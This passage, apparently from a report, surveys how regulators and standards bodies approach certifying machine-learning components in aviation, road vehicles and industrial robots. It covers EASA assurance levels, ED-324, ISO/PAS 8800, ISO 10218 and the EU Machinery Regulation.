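| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | proposal; comments closed 12 August 2026 | adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning |
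| NPA 2025-07 | comments closed March 2026; EASA had yet to publish its responses in September | Levels 1 and 2 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | draft | supervised learning, up to assurance level C |
| Collins altitude adviser | FAA has approved the method of compliance | assurance level D |
| Daedalean traffic detector | two of four audits complete in June 2025 | assurance level C |

The common standard still excludes the two most critical assurance levels, A and B. According to a presentation of the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it cannot be used if the hazard analysis calls for a level above C, and the first edition covers only networks trained in advance on labelled data. For reinforcement learning, EUROCAE plans only a gap analysis, scheduled for June 2027. In Issue 2, EASA likewise said it would initially accept no learned components at level A or B. The proposed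 Issue 3 covers more techniques and a greater degree of automation, but it does not change what EASA accepts while it is still a proposal.

The level depends on the use as well as on the network. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes three versions of a system that recognises airport signs. The version that only shows the signs to the pilots can be level D, a more automated version is level C, and the most automated is level A or B, depending on the aircraft. A manufacturer can therefore get a network approved sooner by limiting what it does. Conventional practice also allows a lower level for a part that has an independent backup, but EASA does not lower a network's level merely because it is part of a larger system. A runtime monitor of the kind that ASTM F3269 describes may make the drone safer without making its network easier to approve.

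Simple arithmetic helps explain the line between levels C and B. A failure in the "major" class, which corresponds to level C, is allowed at most once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 300,000 hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need one year to do this, but a century for the "hazardous" class, which corresponds to level B. This is only a comparison, because authorities do not assign failure rates to software.

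AIA, the American aerospace industry's trade association, argues that a system using AI should not have to meet higher safety requirements than a conventional one with the same risk. Even for conventional level A software, no manufacturer has ever shown by testing that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Authorities accept that software because engineers can trace and review every line, but learned components don't yet have an accepted substitute for this. The safety target can be the same for both even if the evidence differs, which is how EASA describes its approach. For the applicant, though, being excluded from level A has the same effect as a higher requirement.

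Completed approvals are harder to document than planned ones. In June 2025, AIN (2025), an aviation news service, expected Daedalean's detector, which uses a camera to spot other aircraft, to be certified by the end of that year. In October, the pilots' association AOPA wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. The Collins agreement is consistent with this because bad advice about cruising altitude has little effect on safety. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report from June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

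Updating models is another problem. At the panel Evans reported on, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation said that models might one day receive periodic updates without full recertification, but regulators and industry still have to define how. Until they do, a company that discovers a dangerous gap in its training data may face a long approval process before it can install the fix.

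### Cars and robots

Safety cases play a larger part in the newer rules for road vehicles. Since 2021, UN Regulation No. 157 has allowed cars to drive themselves in a motorway lane under limited conditions. A broader draft UN regulation on automated driving would require manufacturers to present a safety case, submit to audits and tests, and report on safety once their vehicles are in use. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the world forum for vehicle regulations, which was due to vote on it in June. UN vehicle regulations bind only the countries that apply them. The United States does not apply them, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval before sale.

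ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives carmakers guidance on AI in safety-related functions, from collecting data to monitoring cars on the road. Carmakers that follow it are also expected to provide an assurance argument. It is voluntary, and as a "publicly available specification" it ranks below a full international standard. ISO must decide within a few years whether to extend, convert or withdraw it.

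In 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. The standard relies on protective functions, such as emergency stops and limits on speed and force, which must be reliable whatever software plans the robot's movements. A factory could therefore use a learned policy inside those limits without proving anything about the policy's neural network. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A manufacturer that let a network decide when to trigger the emergency stop would therefore face a stricter procedure.

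Humanoid robots don't fit these standards well, because many fall over when the power goes off. An emergency stop that makes a robot arm harmless could make a heavy humanoid fall on the person who pressed the button. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. It has to define a safe state for machines that, like aircraft in flight, can reach one only if their controls still work.
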